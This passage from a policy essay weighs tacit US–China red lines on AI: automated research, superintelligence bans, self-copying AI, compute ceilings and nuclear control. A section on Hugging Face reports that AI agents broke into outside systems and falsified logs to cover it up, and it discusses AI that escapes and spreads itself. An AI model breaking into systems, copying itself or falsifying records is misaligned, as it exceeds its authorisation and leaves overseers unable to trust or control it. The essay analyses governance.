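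A rival would have trouble objecting at any earlier point. It could hardly object when AI wrote most of a laboratory's code, because programmers have used automatic tools for decades and no particular percentage stands out. AI might next choose the experiments while people approved the plans, which would be a bigger change. But researchers who approve a hundred plans in a morning are not really choosing between them, so the distinction between advising and deciding would fade, as it can in nuclear command.

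The best candidate for a limit is that an AI system may not start training its successor without a person's approval. A training run is a separate event that ties up thousands of chips, so somebody normally has to authorise it. "No training run without a person's approval" is also easier to state than a cap on the share of work that may be automated. A laboratory could still reduce the approval to a formality, but both sides would know what the rule required.

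The rival could not see whether anyone had given the approval. It could watch a data centre's electricity use from outside and test the models that the company released. Without a leak or a spy, its first sign of a breach might be a sudden improvement in those models, and even then it could only guess that the line had been crossed.

Whether this would be too late depends on how fast the research went. David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that in most projections it would take months or years, which would give a rival time to respond. At the highest speed in the table, however, the laboratory would make 12.5 years of progress if a government took three months to notice and agree on a response.

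Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive the attack would have to be. The example fits automated research badly because a government can refrain from attacking the American power grid, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to automate a little more of their work every month and so would keep moving towards a line whose position nobody knew.

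### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, called for a ban on superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) says the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, former American officials and staff of several leading AI companies.

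"No superintelligence" is as short a rule as "no gas", but soldiers could recognise gas more easily than governments could recognise superintelligence. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Two governments could disagree about how large a margin is significant and how many exceptions "essentially all" allows. If Mazarr is right that progress will be uneven, a model might far surpass people at mathematics and programming but remain mediocre at running a laboratory. One government could then call it superintelligence while the other argued that its laboratory work disqualified it.

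The ban also applies to a result that developers cannot reliably predict before they train a model. A company could therefore break it by accident, and its government might find out only afterwards. Hiding a violation would be easy at first. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a rival that could see a project might struggle to judge how dangerous the AI was.

Rivals might also disagree about when the ban should end. Scientists in each country could reach a different consensus, and "public buy-in" would be hard to compare between a democracy and a one-party state. Each government might suspect the other of preparing to declare that the conditions had been met.

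The word "superintelligence" became less useful in 2026. After the September summit, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Washington's official vocabulary, "no superintelligence" would now mean no AI at all. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen but did not discuss a definition.

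Trump opposes a ban in either sense. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "anything to control or stifle SI". He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, so he may accept narrower rules.

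### AI that copies itself

A ban on self-copying AI would be narrower. It is one of the possible red lines suggested in the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 but doesn't insist on any particular one. More than 200 prominent people signed it when it appeared, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. The idea had already come up in talks between Chinese and Western scientists, who issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" makes a worldwide agreement unlikely for now, though two rivals could still observe the same limit informally.

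The campaign describes its red line on self-replication in two different ways. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* says a system crosses the line by replicating itself without human intervention. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* says the campaign wants to prohibit the deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

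The difference matters to rivals because an investigator can establish whether a copy is running on a stranger's computer, while a system's capability is a matter of degree that depends on how testers set it up and how many attempts they allow. The longer version also covers self-improvement, which raises the problems of automated research again. The limit "No AI spreads by itself" would be easier to recognise than either version.

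A rule against AI copying itself would not be perfectly clear, because AI companies constantly run many copies of the same model and some agents start other agents to help them. The rule would have to cover only copies that nobody had authorised. A government could then still release a self-spreading program as a weapon, because it would have authorised the copies itself.

Both governments should want this limit, because an AI system that escaped its owner and spread through the internet could damage the country that built it as well as its rival. A breach might also be easier to detect than a breach of a limit on automated research, since copies of the system could turn up in the rival's own networks. The victim would still have to work out who had built the system and whether anyone had released it on purpose.

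### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The fifth condition for a tacit limit is that each side controls its own forces, and events in 2026 suggest this could be the hardest to meet. During what VOA describes as a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They then falsified logs to cover up the break-in. The Australian government later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official website for health data.

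The reported offence was breaking into other people's computers, which the World Economic Forum (2025) lists as a separate red line from unauthorised self-replication. But a company that cannot keep its agents out of those computers can hardly guarantee that they will never copy themselves there.

If the victim of the break-in by AI agents had been a Chinese ministry, the American government might have learned about it from Beijing and then had to ask a private company what had happened. When two lost American pilots strafed a Soviet air base in 1950, by contrast, the Air Force knew whom to put on trial. Falsified logs would be especially damaging, because investigators would need accurate records to show that nobody had ordered the break-in.

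Accidents could also be much more frequent. If only one task in ten million led to a break-in, companies whose agents carried out a billion tasks a year would cause about a hundred break-ins a year. A limit would therefore last only if it could survive occasional violations, as the border on the Yalu did.

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could help with this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was one likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical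 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

By Schelling's reasoning, Triolo's trigger is better, because "any unauthorised access" leaves less to argue about than "serious harm". It could produce many messages, but using the channel for small accidents would help build trust in it.

Reporting accidents would not restore control, however. A government might forgive ten accidents if its rival promptly admitted them and made the company fix the fault. If the accidents continued, the government would have good reason to ask whether its rival couldn't stop them or found them useful.

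### The candidates compared

The table applies the five conditions to these four limits, and to the compute ceiling and the nuclear pledge. Each judgement is as of November 2026.

| Limit | Different in kind? | No equally prominent rival? | Visible breach? | Do both prefer mutual observance? | Control of one's own forces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No physical attacks on data centres** | Yes: no attacks is distinct from some attacks. | Partly: a ban on all attacks on the homeland is more familiar but would protect data centres too. | Yes: a missile strike is obvious, though covert sabotage is not. | Probably: an attack risks war, but fear of the other side's dominance could outweigh that. | Yes: armed forces carry out such attacks under orders. |
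| **No AI research without human direction** | Only in words: human approval can shrink to a formality. | No: the line could fall at coding, planning or training. | No: the work happens inside a company. | Uncertain: both could lose control of the AI, but each may hope to win the race. | Partly: there are few leading companies, but they want to automate. |
| **No superintelligence** | Doubtful: the definition depends on margins and exceptions. | No: the White House uses the same word for all AI. | No: a rival may recognise it only after it exists. | No: Trump rejects a ban and says China does too. | Partly: developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. |
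| **No self-copying AI** | Yes for the act, no for the capability. | Partly: the campaign's wording varies, and a ban on break-ins is just as simple. | Sometimes: copies may reach the rival's networks. | Yes: escaped AI could harm both. | No: agents have already broken into outside systems. |
| **Ceiling on training compute** | No: compute is a continuous scale. | No: laws and proposals use five different powers of ten. | Partly: satellites can show a data centre but not what it computes. | No: both governments declined to slow down. | Partly: private companies do the training. |
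| **Human decision on nuclear use** | Yes: either a person decides or a machine does. | Mostly: both leaders affirmed the same words in 2024, but looser versions have followed. | No: outsiders cannot inspect the software. | Yes: leaders want to keep the decision. | Mostly: nuclear forces are under tight state control. |
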